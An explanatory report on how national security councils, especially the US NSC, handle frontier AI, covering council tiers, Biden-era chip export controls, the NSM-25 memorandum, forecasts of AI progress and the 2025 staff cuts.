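# How national security councils organise responses to rapid progress in frontier technology

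## What a national security council does

A national security council is a committee in which a head of government and senior ministers or officials consider security questions that involve several departments. A typical question is whether to ban exports of a technology, which affects trade, alliances, military planning and intelligence work. No single ministry handles all of these, so the council brings the ministries together before the head of government decides. The United States has had such a body since 1947 and Britain since 2010; Japan, Germany and China have their own versions. These councils now also deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

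### Council, secretariat and adviser

Americans use "NSC" to mean the committee that Congress created, the staff who serve it, or the interagency process, which is the series of meetings where departments reconcile their positions (Congressional Research Service, *The National Security Council*, 2022).

Congress created the National Security Council in the National Security Act of 1947 to advise the president on integrating domestic, foreign and military policy. It cannot overrule the president. Its core statutory members are the president, the vice-president and the secretaries of State, Defense, Treasury and Energy, and each president may add others. The Trump administration's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), the memorandum that sets out the present system, adds the attorney general, the interior secretary, the White House chief of staff and the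 national security adviser. It also lists the director of the White House pandemic office as a statutory member. The Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff attend but do not vote, which should help to keep intelligence and military advice out of politics.

The secretariat, which Americans call the NSC staff, prepares the papers, convenes the departments and follows up decisions. It includes permanent White House employees and detailees, career officials whom a department or agency lends for a year or two. Federal law caps the policy staff at 200. Curlee (2026), in *The Purge*, writes that detailees bring their home agency's knowledge into the White House and give that agency working-level contact with the president's staff.

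The national security adviser runs this staff and also advises the president personally. These two jobs can conflict, because an adviser with strong opinions may be tempted to present other people's opinions badly. Adams-Smith, a retired diplomat who helped manage the council's paperwork from 2011 to 2013, writes that most observers still consider Brent Scowcroft, adviser to George H. W. Bush, the model. Scowcroft avoided publicity and acted as an honest broker among the departments.

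Britain's council is a cabinet committee, so its ministers make collective decisions that bind the whole government, whereas American secretaries advise the president. According to the UK government, the National Security Adviser is the principal adviser to the prime minister and cabinet on national security, while an executive deputy heads the National Security Secretariat. A separate Joint Intelligence Organisation writes independent assessments for the council.

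### One decision, four tiers

Scowcroft also built the structure of meetings that every American administration has used, under varying names, since 1989.

| Tier | Chair | Usual attendees | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Coordination Committee | A member of the NSC staff | Assistant secretaries | Establishes facts and drafts options on one country, region or subject |
| Deputies Committee | Principal deputy national security adviser | Deputy heads of departments | Tests the options; later monitors how departments carry out the decision |
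| Principals Committee | National security adviser | Cabinet secretaries | Settles what it can and makes recommendations to the president |
| National Security Council | President | Members and advisers | Advises the president, who decides |

Suppose an American company has trained a model that finds and exploits software flaws without human help, and buyers in several countries want copies. The US government must decide whether to restrict exports of the model.

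The work would start in a Policy Coordination Committee. The Commerce Department, which licenses exports of civilian technology with military uses, would explain what a rule could cover and how long it would take to write. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the government, would report what the model can do. State would predict how allies would react to a ban that included them. Defense would want to know what an enemy could do with the model, and perhaps whether its own forces could use it. Treasury would estimate the cost to the company and its investors, and Justice would look for legal authority. The intelligence agencies would judge how soon a foreign laboratory could build an equivalent, since a ban would achieve little if that took only three months. The committee would then produce a paper with several options: unrestricted export, a licence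 requirement for some countries, or a ban on selling copies that still lets foreigners use the model on the company's own servers.

The deputies would then look for weaknesses in the paper. They might ask who would detect a breach, or send the draft back because nobody had estimated the cost of enforcement. The Commerce Department would write and enforce the restriction, but under the present rules it is neither a council member nor a regular attendee of the Deputies Committee, so it takes part only if the chair invites it.

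Under the Trump administration's memorandum, the Principals Committee reaches consensus when every voting attendee present backs the same option or formally abstains, and the minutes record each vote. If State and Defense want licences and Treasury formally objects, the question goes up to the full council. The principals vote separately on whether the president needs to consider the matter, and one dissent in that vote also sends it up. Adams-Smith writes that officials traditionally try to settle questions at the lowest level possible, so meetings led by the president are fairly rare. If the licence question got that far, the president would hear the disagreement directly and choose, and the deputies would check that Commerce wrote the rule as ordered.

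Skipping each level causes a different problem. Without the working-level meeting, the people who know the details never compare them. In Curlee's example, the Pentagon plans a military operation without the State Department, and the options paper loses its diplomatic ways out before the president sees it. Without the deputies, a weak paper reaches cabinet secretaries who have no time to examine it closely, and nobody is responsible for regularly checking what happens afterwards. Adams-Smith notes that a secretary who never gets a hearing among the principals may turn to leaks or social media. If the full council does not meet on a contested question, the president depends on one person's summary of the dispute.

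Adams-Smith describes a case from early 2026 in which the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security deployed new anti-drone technology without coordinating the deployment, and the Federal Aviation Administration responded by closing the airspace over El Paso. A working-level meeting would plausibly have caught the problem, though nobody can show that it would have. Both Adams-Smith and Curlee are defending a system they helped to run. The White House dismissed Curlee from the staff during cuts in April 2025, and Curlee writes that regular meetings of assistant secretaries never resumed afterwards.

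Formal process also has drawbacks. Two of Barack Obama's defence secretaries, Robert Gates and Leon Panetta, accused his NSC staff of micromanaging the departments, and critics of Joe Biden's staff found it slow. Presidents therefore use a shorter process when secrecy or speed matters. The Belfer Center's *The U.S. National Security Council (NSC)* describes "small groups" of principals or deputies that replace the larger meetings, and John F. Kennedy handled the Cuban missile crisis through an ad hoc group of this kind. A small group can work well if its members already have good staff work to draw on. It is riskier on a new subject, because it may leave out the only person who understands the technology.

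### Five questions to ask of any council

The export case involves several different jobs, and a government can do one well and another badly. Five questions separate them.

1. Who convenes the departments? In Washington the adviser and the NSC staff control the agenda and the invitations, which matters a good deal to a department without a regular seat.
2. Who supplies technical judgement? Intelligence agencies know about foreign states. Finding out what an AI model can do takes a technical assessor, such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, with access to the model and people who can test it.
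3. Who plans for fast progress? The Trump administration's memorandum gives the American council and its staff the task of long-term strategic planning, but the same people also handle the week's emergencies.
4. Who decides, above all in a crisis? The American president can decide alone. A British prime minister normally needs the agreement of colleagues, and the National Security Secretariat organises crisis response through COBR, the government's emergency committee.
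5. Who scrutinises? Congress funds the American council and fixes its statutory membership, but the Senate does not confirm the adviser, who rarely testifies. The Congressional Research Service records both sides of a long argument about this: some want the adviser to answer to Congress like other senior officials, and others hold that a president is entitled to confidential advice.

### Why frontier AI strains the machinery

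The founders of the American council were concerned about secrets kept within the government. Franklin Roosevelt had not told his vice-president, Harry Truman, about the Manhattan Project, and Congress wanted to prevent a repetition. With frontier AI, the secret may be held outside the government. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic and published its report on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, and that much of the recent speed-up came from internal models that Anthropic had not released. A council that studied only products on the market would have missed that part of the speed-up.

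METR's access did not make the evidence public. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR estimated the overall speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. Officials who rely on the published version must either trust METR's judgement or find a way to see the data themselves.

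The National Security Act of 1947 made some room for industrial and technical knowledge on the US council. It gave a seat to the chairman of the National Security Resources Board, who dealt with industrial mobilisation, and let the president add the chairman of the Research and Development Board. Congress later removed the Resources Board chairman's seat, and membership narrowed to diplomacy and defence before widening again to include the Treasury and Energy departments.

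Speed is a second difficulty. Curlee estimates that a new member of the NSC staff needs 12 to 18 months to learn the job. By METR's best-known measure, the length of software tasks that frontier models can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in 12 months and more than twentyfold in 18, so a paper written at the start of a detailee's tour may be badly out of date by the end.

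The effects also reach more departments than the council's usual business does. The model in the export case is a product, a weapon, a research tool and a threat to programmers' jobs. Departments of labour, education and health would have reason to care about it, but they have no seat on the council either.

### How far the forecasts differ

A council planning for fast progress needs some idea of how fast it will be. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary, and careful forecasters name narrower milestones. Two forecasts with different dates may therefore refer to different events.

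Many of them rely on the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model should complete successfully half the time. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, or that it can do any two-hour job. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few tasks that long.

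Two outside checks suggest that METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the exact values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that equal multiples of task length are not equal gains in difficulty: going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A steady doubling may therefore hide uneven progress.

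METR extended its tests on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

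The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has repeatedly changed its forecast dates in response to evidence of this kind. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and conceded that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, corresponds to that milestone.

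On 10 November, after METR's report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Roughly, a company with such AI researchers would rather dismiss all its human ones than go without them. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put only a 50% chance on the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029. The METR report was the largest single reason for the change, so the new forecast is limited by that report's redactions and wide range. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also acknowledge that their quick modelling may contain errors.

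Others read the same autumn's evidence differently. The commentator thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside the companies fall far short of what METR's chart and *AI 2027* imply, and that the gap is widening. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* partly support his argument. In October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. These tasks are much shorter than the ones at the top of METR's chart. But the first figure had doubled from 23% in March, and the second had nearly tripled from 13%.

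The disagreement matters more to a council's planners than any one date. A plan that needs until 2030 to work would fail if Lifland and colleagues are right, and thezvi adds that a plan with no fallback is also bad if the decisive events do not come in 2027.

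## The American council before 2025: chip export controls and the 2024 AI memorandum

Joe Biden's council planned for AI with much less evidence about its pace than the forecasters of 2026 have. It produced two large policies. In October 2022 the United States stopped selling China its most advanced AI chips and much of the machinery for making them, to hold China back before AI became decisive. In October 2024 Biden signed a memorandum, known as NSM-25, that gave the national security agencies dozens of tasks to prepare the American government for frontier AI.

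### The technology directorate

The NSC staff works in directorates, each responsible for a region or a subject. Early in 2021 Biden's team added one for technology and national security. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia, who interviewed 33 former Biden officials for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), write that this directorate coordinated policy on technological competition with China. Its staff also held posts in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the president's science office. Joint posts like these give a council some technical judgement of its own, so it depends less on what the departments choose to tell it.

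Tarun Chhabra headed the directorate. According to his Aspen Security Forum biography, *Tarun Chhabra*, he led the development of policy on export controls, industrial strategy, investment screening and data security. Chris McGuire, a career official, was his deputy from 2022 to 2024 and, according to CFR's *Chris McGuire*, coordinated all government policy on AI, semiconductors and technology competition with China.

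Several of these officials had worked out the policy before they had the power to carry it out. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, traces the ideas to two institutions. At the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan co-wrote reports calling for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. McGuire led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. Its 750-page report in 2021 recommended export controls on China. By then all four had joined the administration, working across the NSC staff and the science office. Their appointments brought expertise into the White House quickly, but also meant that some of the people drafting the options had already argued in public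 for one of them.

The directorate could coordinate policy but could not issue rules, which was the job of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The State Department handled much of the diplomacy. In December 2022 it opened an office of 60 to 70 people, nicknamed China House, to coordinate its China work around the world. Its special envoy for critical and emerging technology also had an office that helped coordinate chip and AI policy. Inside the White House, a separate economics directorate remained responsible for sanctions and investment screening. Chhabra's job was to get Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to agree on one text. The directorate lasted only a few months after Biden left office. The Trump administration dismissed its new head in April 2025 and later closed it.

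### The case for restricting chips

Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips. Nvidia designs the best of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese companies build the machines that chip factories need. China depended on all of these suppliers, so a government that controlled them could limit how much computing power Chinese AI companies had.

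In 2019 the first Trump administration put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, which forbids sales of American technology to a listed company without a licence. Suppliers kept selling to Huawei, arguing that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration therefore applied the foreign direct product rule, which extends American jurisdiction to goods made anywhere in the world with American inputs or know-how. TSMC then needed the US government's permission to supply Huawei with chips made in Taiwan.

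Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave the strategic argument in a speech on 16 September 2022. The United States had long used a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. According to JD Supra, Sullivan said that advanced logic and memory chips were so fundamental that the country must now keep "as large of a lead as possible". Under the old approach, Washington could let China buy a technology once America had something better, but a country that wants the largest possible lead has no reason to release older technology that is still useful.

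This argument depends on computing power being very valuable, which was a minority view in 2022. In the CFR podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, Sebastian Mallaby recalls that people inside the AI laboratories believed in scaling laws, the pattern that models improve as developers add data and computing power, but few people outside did. The council acted on a forecast of fast progress before most governments had one, and ChatGPT appeared only in the month after the rule.

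The public justification was narrower, focusing on the Chinese military's use of AI chips, especially for weapons of mass destruction. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says some allies found this an incomplete explanation for reversing 25 years of American trade policy. They got the fuller explanation, the strategic importance of frontier AI itself, only with NSM-25 two years later. Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Trump administration's AI plan, rejects the military explanation. He told The Wire China that the real aim was economic competition, because the Chinese army would find the chips it needed with or without the controls.

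### From a plan to a rule

Biden's officials began work on controls for chipmaking equipment during the presidential transition. The plan grew to include chips and to use the foreign direct product rule against foreign suppliers. Biden told his staff to "use a scalpel" on the controls, but to "go for the jugular" in technological competition more broadly. Sullivan called the compromise "small yard, high fence". According to the NZ Herald, he explained that the yard contains the chokepoints for foundational technologies, and the fence has to be high enough to keep competitors from exploiting them.

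The preparation was unexpectedly used against Russia. At a Christmas party in 2021, with Russian troops on Ukraine's border, Sullivan asked why the United States should not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. The United States applied the foreign direct product rule to Russia as soon as the invasion began in February 2022.

Biden had approved the China controls by early 2022, but months of talks with allies followed. Two events then hurried the council. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. In August Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises around the island. One former official told The Wire China that the controls were not a response to the exercises, but that the exercises "clarified"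 the need to act quickly. Later in August the government told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell the H100 and the older A100 to China.

BIS published the full rule on 7 October 2022. It restricted exports of high-performance chips and of equipment for making advanced chips, and it set a presumption of denial for China, which means officials refuse a licence unless there is a special reason to grant one. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, describes another provision, on "U.S. persons", which stopped American citizens and green card holders from supporting certain advanced chipmaking in China. Companies immediately had to suspend some of their work there until they obtained exemptions. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls the package the most expansive export control action in decades.

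### Bringing in Japan and the Netherlands

An American ban on chipmaking machines would achieve little if China could buy similar ones from ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan. American officials had been negotiating with both governments for months without success when the White House decided to go ahead alone. Alan Estevez, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, called the decision a "down payment" that would show allies the United States was willing to bear some of the cost.

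It seems to have at least moved the talks along. In January 2023 Sullivan met his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately at Blair House, the government's guest house. He gave them three arrows stitched onto white cloth, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. By the end of the month both countries had agreed to follow. When other Dutch and Japanese officials took over the negotiations, Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, took a larger part on the American side. One person familiar with the talks said she was quite willing to threaten the allies.

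The three governments never fully agreed on which companies and tools to restrict, or on whether their citizens could go on servicing machines already in China. The American rules were stricter on each point. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan wanted to keep AI away from China's military, and that it could accept the lost sales but not a conflict with the United States. An alliance on those terms probably needs constant American attention to last.

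### Revisions and the diffusion rule

Nvidia quickly designed the A800 and H800, which it could legally sell to China. Officials argued for months in 2023 over where to put the new limit. Commerce, which had to enforce the rule, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equal to the A800, but three other departments and the White House refused. The rule of October 2023 banned sales of both chips to China and extended the restrictions to the overseas facilities of companies with headquarters in China. The council process settled the disagreement, but it took a year, during which Chinese companies could buy the modified chips.

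In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and applied the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. In January 2025 it required closer scrutiny of chip factories, after reports in October 2024 that TSMC might unknowingly have made chips for Huawei. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes a "continuous churn" of updates that left observers struggling to follow the rules. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, replied that her officials did their best with the information they had, which kept changing.

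By then officials worried that China was obtaining chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates. In January 2025 they responded with the AI diffusion rule, which regulated exports of AI chips to the whole world and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, about 120 countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import, and China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on the rule, said that having more American chips abroad meant more of them would reach China, but that tighter restrictions might leave more room for Chinese suppliers.

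Nvidia attacked the rule as a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret". Sullivan had previewed it in a speech three months earlier and said it came out of a year of conversations with allies, industry and partners. Both descriptions could be true, since companies left out of private consultations would not know what was being drafted. Critics outside the industry objected to the rule's breadth. The Week's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?* cites the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, who found a ban on exports to China sensible but limits on 120 other countries much harder to justify.

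After Donald Trump became president, his adviser on AI, David Sacks, demanded the rule's repeal in May 2025, and five days later Commerce announced that it had rescinded it. Sacks still wanted to stop illegal diversion to China, but argued that this should not prevent legitimate sales elsewhere. Most of the earlier controls formally stayed in force, but in August Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a less powerful chip that his own administration had banned, in return for 15% of the revenue.

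### Whether the controls slowed China

The best evidence that the controls worked is China's shortage of advanced chips. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, told Congress that China could make only about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, far fewer than its companies wanted. Liza Tobin, who was China director on the council's staff under Trump and Biden, called advanced chips China's biggest constraint in AI. Chinese buyers were eager to get degraded Nvidia chips, which supports this view, since they would have needed these chips less if China could make enough good ones.

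But the controls left large gaps. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, although China's share of its total revenue fell from 21% to 13% because sales elsewhere grew faster. Smuggling was another gap. Nvidia claimed there was no evidence of diversion, but Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who published a report on smuggling in March 2025, called that claim uninformed. Raimondo, who had enforced the controls, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand".

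A more serious objection is that the controls created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia told The Wire China that the controls had "enriched Huawei, without a single benefit in return". *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, published in the opinion newsletter The Dossier, makes the same argument with newer figures. It reports that Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise 60%, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. But revenue does not show how good the chips are, or whether Chinese AI companies have more computing power than they would have had with free access to Nvidia's chips.

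In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra answers that China's drive for self-sufficiency began earlier, with the first Trump administration's measures against the Chinese telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. He thinks the controls are valuable until China can make the technology at scale, and wants to delay that point by restricting components and servicing as well. Chhabra has reasons to defend the controls, since he designed them and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies.

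Nobody in this debate has measured how far Chinese AI would have advanced without the controls. The controls probably restricted China's supply of computing power in 2025 and also gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei. Which effect matters more depends partly on how soon decisive advances in AI come. A temporary shortage could benefit the United States greatly if they come within a few years. If they take until the 2040s, China has time to build its own industry, and the United States will have given up chip sales for much less benefit.

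### Technology diplomacy with India

The council also used technology to attract partners. Biden and Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, announced an initiative on critical and emerging technology in May 2022. Sullivan and his Indian counterpart, Ajit Doval, held its first full meeting in Washington in January 2023, the same month as the Blair House talks. Their staffs ran the initiative because its subjects, including semiconductors, space, telecommunications and jet engines, fell under many ministries in each country.

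This was useful, for example, when General Electric wanted to make fighter engines jointly with an Indian company, which required American approval to share sensitive technology. At the first meeting the American side promised a quick review of the application, and the companies signed a preliminary agreement that June. An adviser can put pressure on several departments at once, which a single ministry cannot do. The council's policies could still conflict. Two years later the diffusion rule placed India in the middle group of countries, with limits on its chip imports.

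In February 2025, after the change of government, Trump and Modi announced a new technology initiative, called TRUST, that covered many of the same subjects. A partnership that depends on two advisers' staffs is still fragile, because a new president can replace one of those staffs in a day.

### The orders in NSM-25

On 24 October 2024 Sullivan presented NSM-25 in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington. Biden had ordered the memorandum a year earlier, in his executive order on AI. The public text, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), is nearly 40 pages long and covers testing, espionage, computing power, skilled workers, the government's own use of AI and relations with other countries. The memorandum also has a classified annex.

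The AI Safety Institute, a part of the Commerce Department that the Trump administration later renamed CAISI, became AI companies' main government contact for testing. Biden ordered it to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. It was to check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts without human direction, or automate the creation of other models that could do these things. It was then to send the results to the developer and the national security adviser. Biden assigned classified tests to agencies with the relevant secrets, giving cyberattacks to the National Security Agency (NSA) and nuclear and radiological risks to the Energy Department. The Energy Department had to be able to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

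The NSC staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had to review the president's intelligence priorities so that agencies would give more attention to foreign threats against American AI companies. The intelligence office also had to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and how foreigners could disrupt them. The committee that screens foreign investments had to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training methods or to model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned.

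**Computing power.** Defense, Energy and the intelligence agencies had to consider the needs of large-scale AI whenever they planned new computing facilities. The White House chief of staff had to coordinate faster permits for data centres and power plants. Sullivan said that the country needed to add "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years. CSIS compares this with a total American generating capacity of about 1,250 gigawatts. Much of the authority over budgets and permits, CSIS notes, belongs to Congress, the states and local governments, so the White House could do little more than persuade them.

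Biden made it a national security priority to bring foreign AI specialists to the United States. Sullivan, his national security adviser, had to convene the departments to find ways to speed up visas for people working in sensitive technologies. Other orders dealt with hiring and training inside the government.

The 2024 memorandum required the chief AI officers of 11 departments and agencies to form an AI National Security Coordination Group, with chairs from the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The group was to harmonise how agencies bought, tested and used AI. It dealt with the government's own systems, which the memorandum left to the agencies that would use them to evaluate. The Commerce Department was not among the 11, although it housed the institute that tested frontier models.

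Most orders had a deadline, which the memorandum counted in days from its signature.

| Deadline | Who | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2024 (30 days) | Defense and the intelligence office | Set up a working group on buying AI |
| 8 December 2024 (45 days) | Eleven chief AI officers | Form the Coordination Group |
| 22 January 2025 (90 days) | NSC staff and the intelligence office | Review intelligence priorities |
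| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | NSA and Energy | Develop rapid tests for cyber and nuclear risks |
| 21 February 2025 (120 days) | State | Write a strategy on international AI norms |
| 22 April 2025 (180 days) | AI Safety Institute | Pursue tests of two unreleased models and issue guidance to developers |
| 22 May 2025 (210 days) | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks |
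| 21 July 2025 (270 days) | The institute, Energy and other agencies | Send the president their first annual reports |
| 24 October 2025 (365 days) | Coordination Group | Report on shared AI systems |
| 17 April 2026 (540 days) | Science office, NSC staff and the pandemic office | Write guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

Biden left office 88 days after issuing the memorandum, so only the first two deadlines in the table fell within his presidency. The third came two days after it ended.

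### The pace that Biden's officials expected

Sullivan said in his speech that the experts he had met over four years agreed on the importance of AI but disagreed about what would come next. Some expected capabilities to keep growing exponentially and to transform the world within the decade. Others thought progress had reached a plateau or soon would, so the main work would be applying existing systems. Sullivan did not side with either group. He said his job was to prepare the government for "the entire spectrum of possibilities" in 2025, 2027, 2030 and beyond.

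NSM-25 leans towards the faster view of AI progress. It states that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating". It names four of them: better algorithms, more efficient hardware, growing investment and larger training datasets. It concludes cautiously that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose", and gives no probabilities or dates for AGI.

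The 2024 AI memorandum allowed for error mainly by making the policy easy to update. It defined a frontier model as one near the cutting edge of performance, so the definition moves as the technology does. It treated model weights as the asset most worth protecting at the time, but added that future kinds of AI might depend on something else. The rules for the government's own use of AI went into a separate framework that the Deputies Committee could amend without a new presidential memorandum. Departments had to review their guidance every year, and several had to send the president annual reports for at least five years.

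This suits gradual change better than sudden change. Sullivan warned that an application of AI could look fundamentally different in six weeks, yet the first annual report on model testing was due after nine months. The institute was to pass its findings to the developer and to government officials as it made them, so a dangerous test result would not have had to wait for the report. But the public text does not specify what the government would do next. It sets no capability threshold at which the Principals Committee would meet, and it has no separate plan in case the exponential forecasts turn out to be right. The classified annex may have contained such provisions, but if it did not, the same schedule applied to the "entire spectrum" of possibilities.

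### Criticisms and replies

Some critics thought that the White House kept too much control for itself. Chivvis and Hsia report that senior congressional staff accused it of excessive secrecy over China strategy, and that some Republicans considered China House a bureaucratic power grab. Former officials replied that the older offices worked in isolation and could not manage a global competition. The chip controls partly support their argument, since a rule involving four departments and two allied governments needed a coordinator. But Congress had much less opportunity to question that coordinator than to question Raimondo.

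The complaint of slowness applies to both policies. The controls took most of two years to prepare, and the AI memorandum came so late that others had to carry out nearly all of it. CSIS adds that agencies had already struggled for years to reform the hiring and purchasing practices they were to reform again under NSM-25. Although Biden's officials could fairly answer that consultation takes time and that the chip rule would have been worse without it, the diffusion rule lasted only four months after a year of consultation.

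Testing depended on the companies' goodwill. The order to test two models applied only "subject to private sector cooperation", and the institute could recommend changes to a dangerous model but could not block its release. A senior official told CSIS that the institute already had voluntary agreements with companies to test new systems before release. These agreements were a reasonable start, and cooperation can give testers better access than a legal demand would, but they offered no protection if a company declined to take part or saw an advantage in releasing a model first.

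The Trump administration objected to the burden NSM-25 placed on the government's own use of AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced NSM-25 in June 2026, blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) added that NSM-25 had imposed "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. The charge of bureaucracy has some basis, since agencies had to appoint chief AI officers, set up governance boards, keep inventories of high-impact uses and follow minimum practices for managing risk. The charge about vendors is less consistent with the text of NSM-25, which called for procurement rules to help companies without experienced contracting teams compete. The fact sheet gives no example of a dependency that NSM-25 caused.

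Sullivan had already answered the general complaint by arguing that officials who are unsure whether a system is safe will be slow to use it, and that safety standards had allowed early trains to run faster. CSIS similarly argues that staff who know exactly what the rules forbid worry less about damaging their careers by trying something new. Chief AI officers could also waive the risk rules when these would seriously impede critical operations. None of this proves that NSM-25 sped up adoption, and it was in force under a sympathetic president too briefly to test the claim. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the privacy group EPIC makes the opposite complaint about the replacement memorandum, that it gives agencies little information on how to protect civil liberties in practice.

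### What the agencies had carried out by June 2026

Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026, 589 days after Biden signed it. By then every deadline in the table had passed, though the agencies had not necessarily met them. On his first day back in office, Trump had revoked the executive order that the memorandum was based on, and three days later he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under that order. From then on, an official who worked hard on NSM-25 risked producing something the new White House did not want.

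Two of the orders have a public record. On the same day as the memorandum, the government published the framework on its own use of AI, which included a ban on removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. Chivvis and Hsia report that Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a similar principle in Lima that November.

The AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart also tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December 2024. Anthropic released its model two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so strictly only the o1 test counts towards the two he ordered.

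The rest is much harder to establish from outside, because the agencies' progress reports were to go to the president through the national security adviser, and the Coordination Group also reported to the adviser. By July 2025, the Trump administration had largely dismantled the US Agency for International Development, one of the seven organisations due to give the president a full account that month.

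## The 2025 cuts to the American council's staff

On 22 January 2025, the day the NSM-25 review of intelligence priorities was due, the White House sent home about 160 career officials on the NSC staff. By the end of May it had also dismissed the staff's technology director, replaced the national security adviser and let go dozens more policy experts. The administration said it was removing a slow bureaucracy that did not share the president's aims. Several former officials objected that the people who had lost their jobs were the ones who made departments work together.

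### January to May 2025

The 160 were detailees from the State Department, the FBI, the CIA and other agencies. Brian McCormack, chief of staff to the new national security adviser, Mike Waltz, told them in a two-minute phone call to come in only if the council's leaders contacted them. According to Fortune's *Trump staff sends 160 national security aides home* (2025), Waltz wanted a staff "100% aligned with the president's agenda". Trump had a personal reason to distrust detailees, because in 2019 two career officers on the staff had reported his phone call with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and their reports led to his first impeachment.

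Earlier presidents had usually kept such people for a while. Curlee writes that Trump kept about 50 of Obama's officials in 2017, and that most of Trump's career staff stayed on for weeks or months under Biden in 2021. Sullivan had asked the incoming team to do the same.

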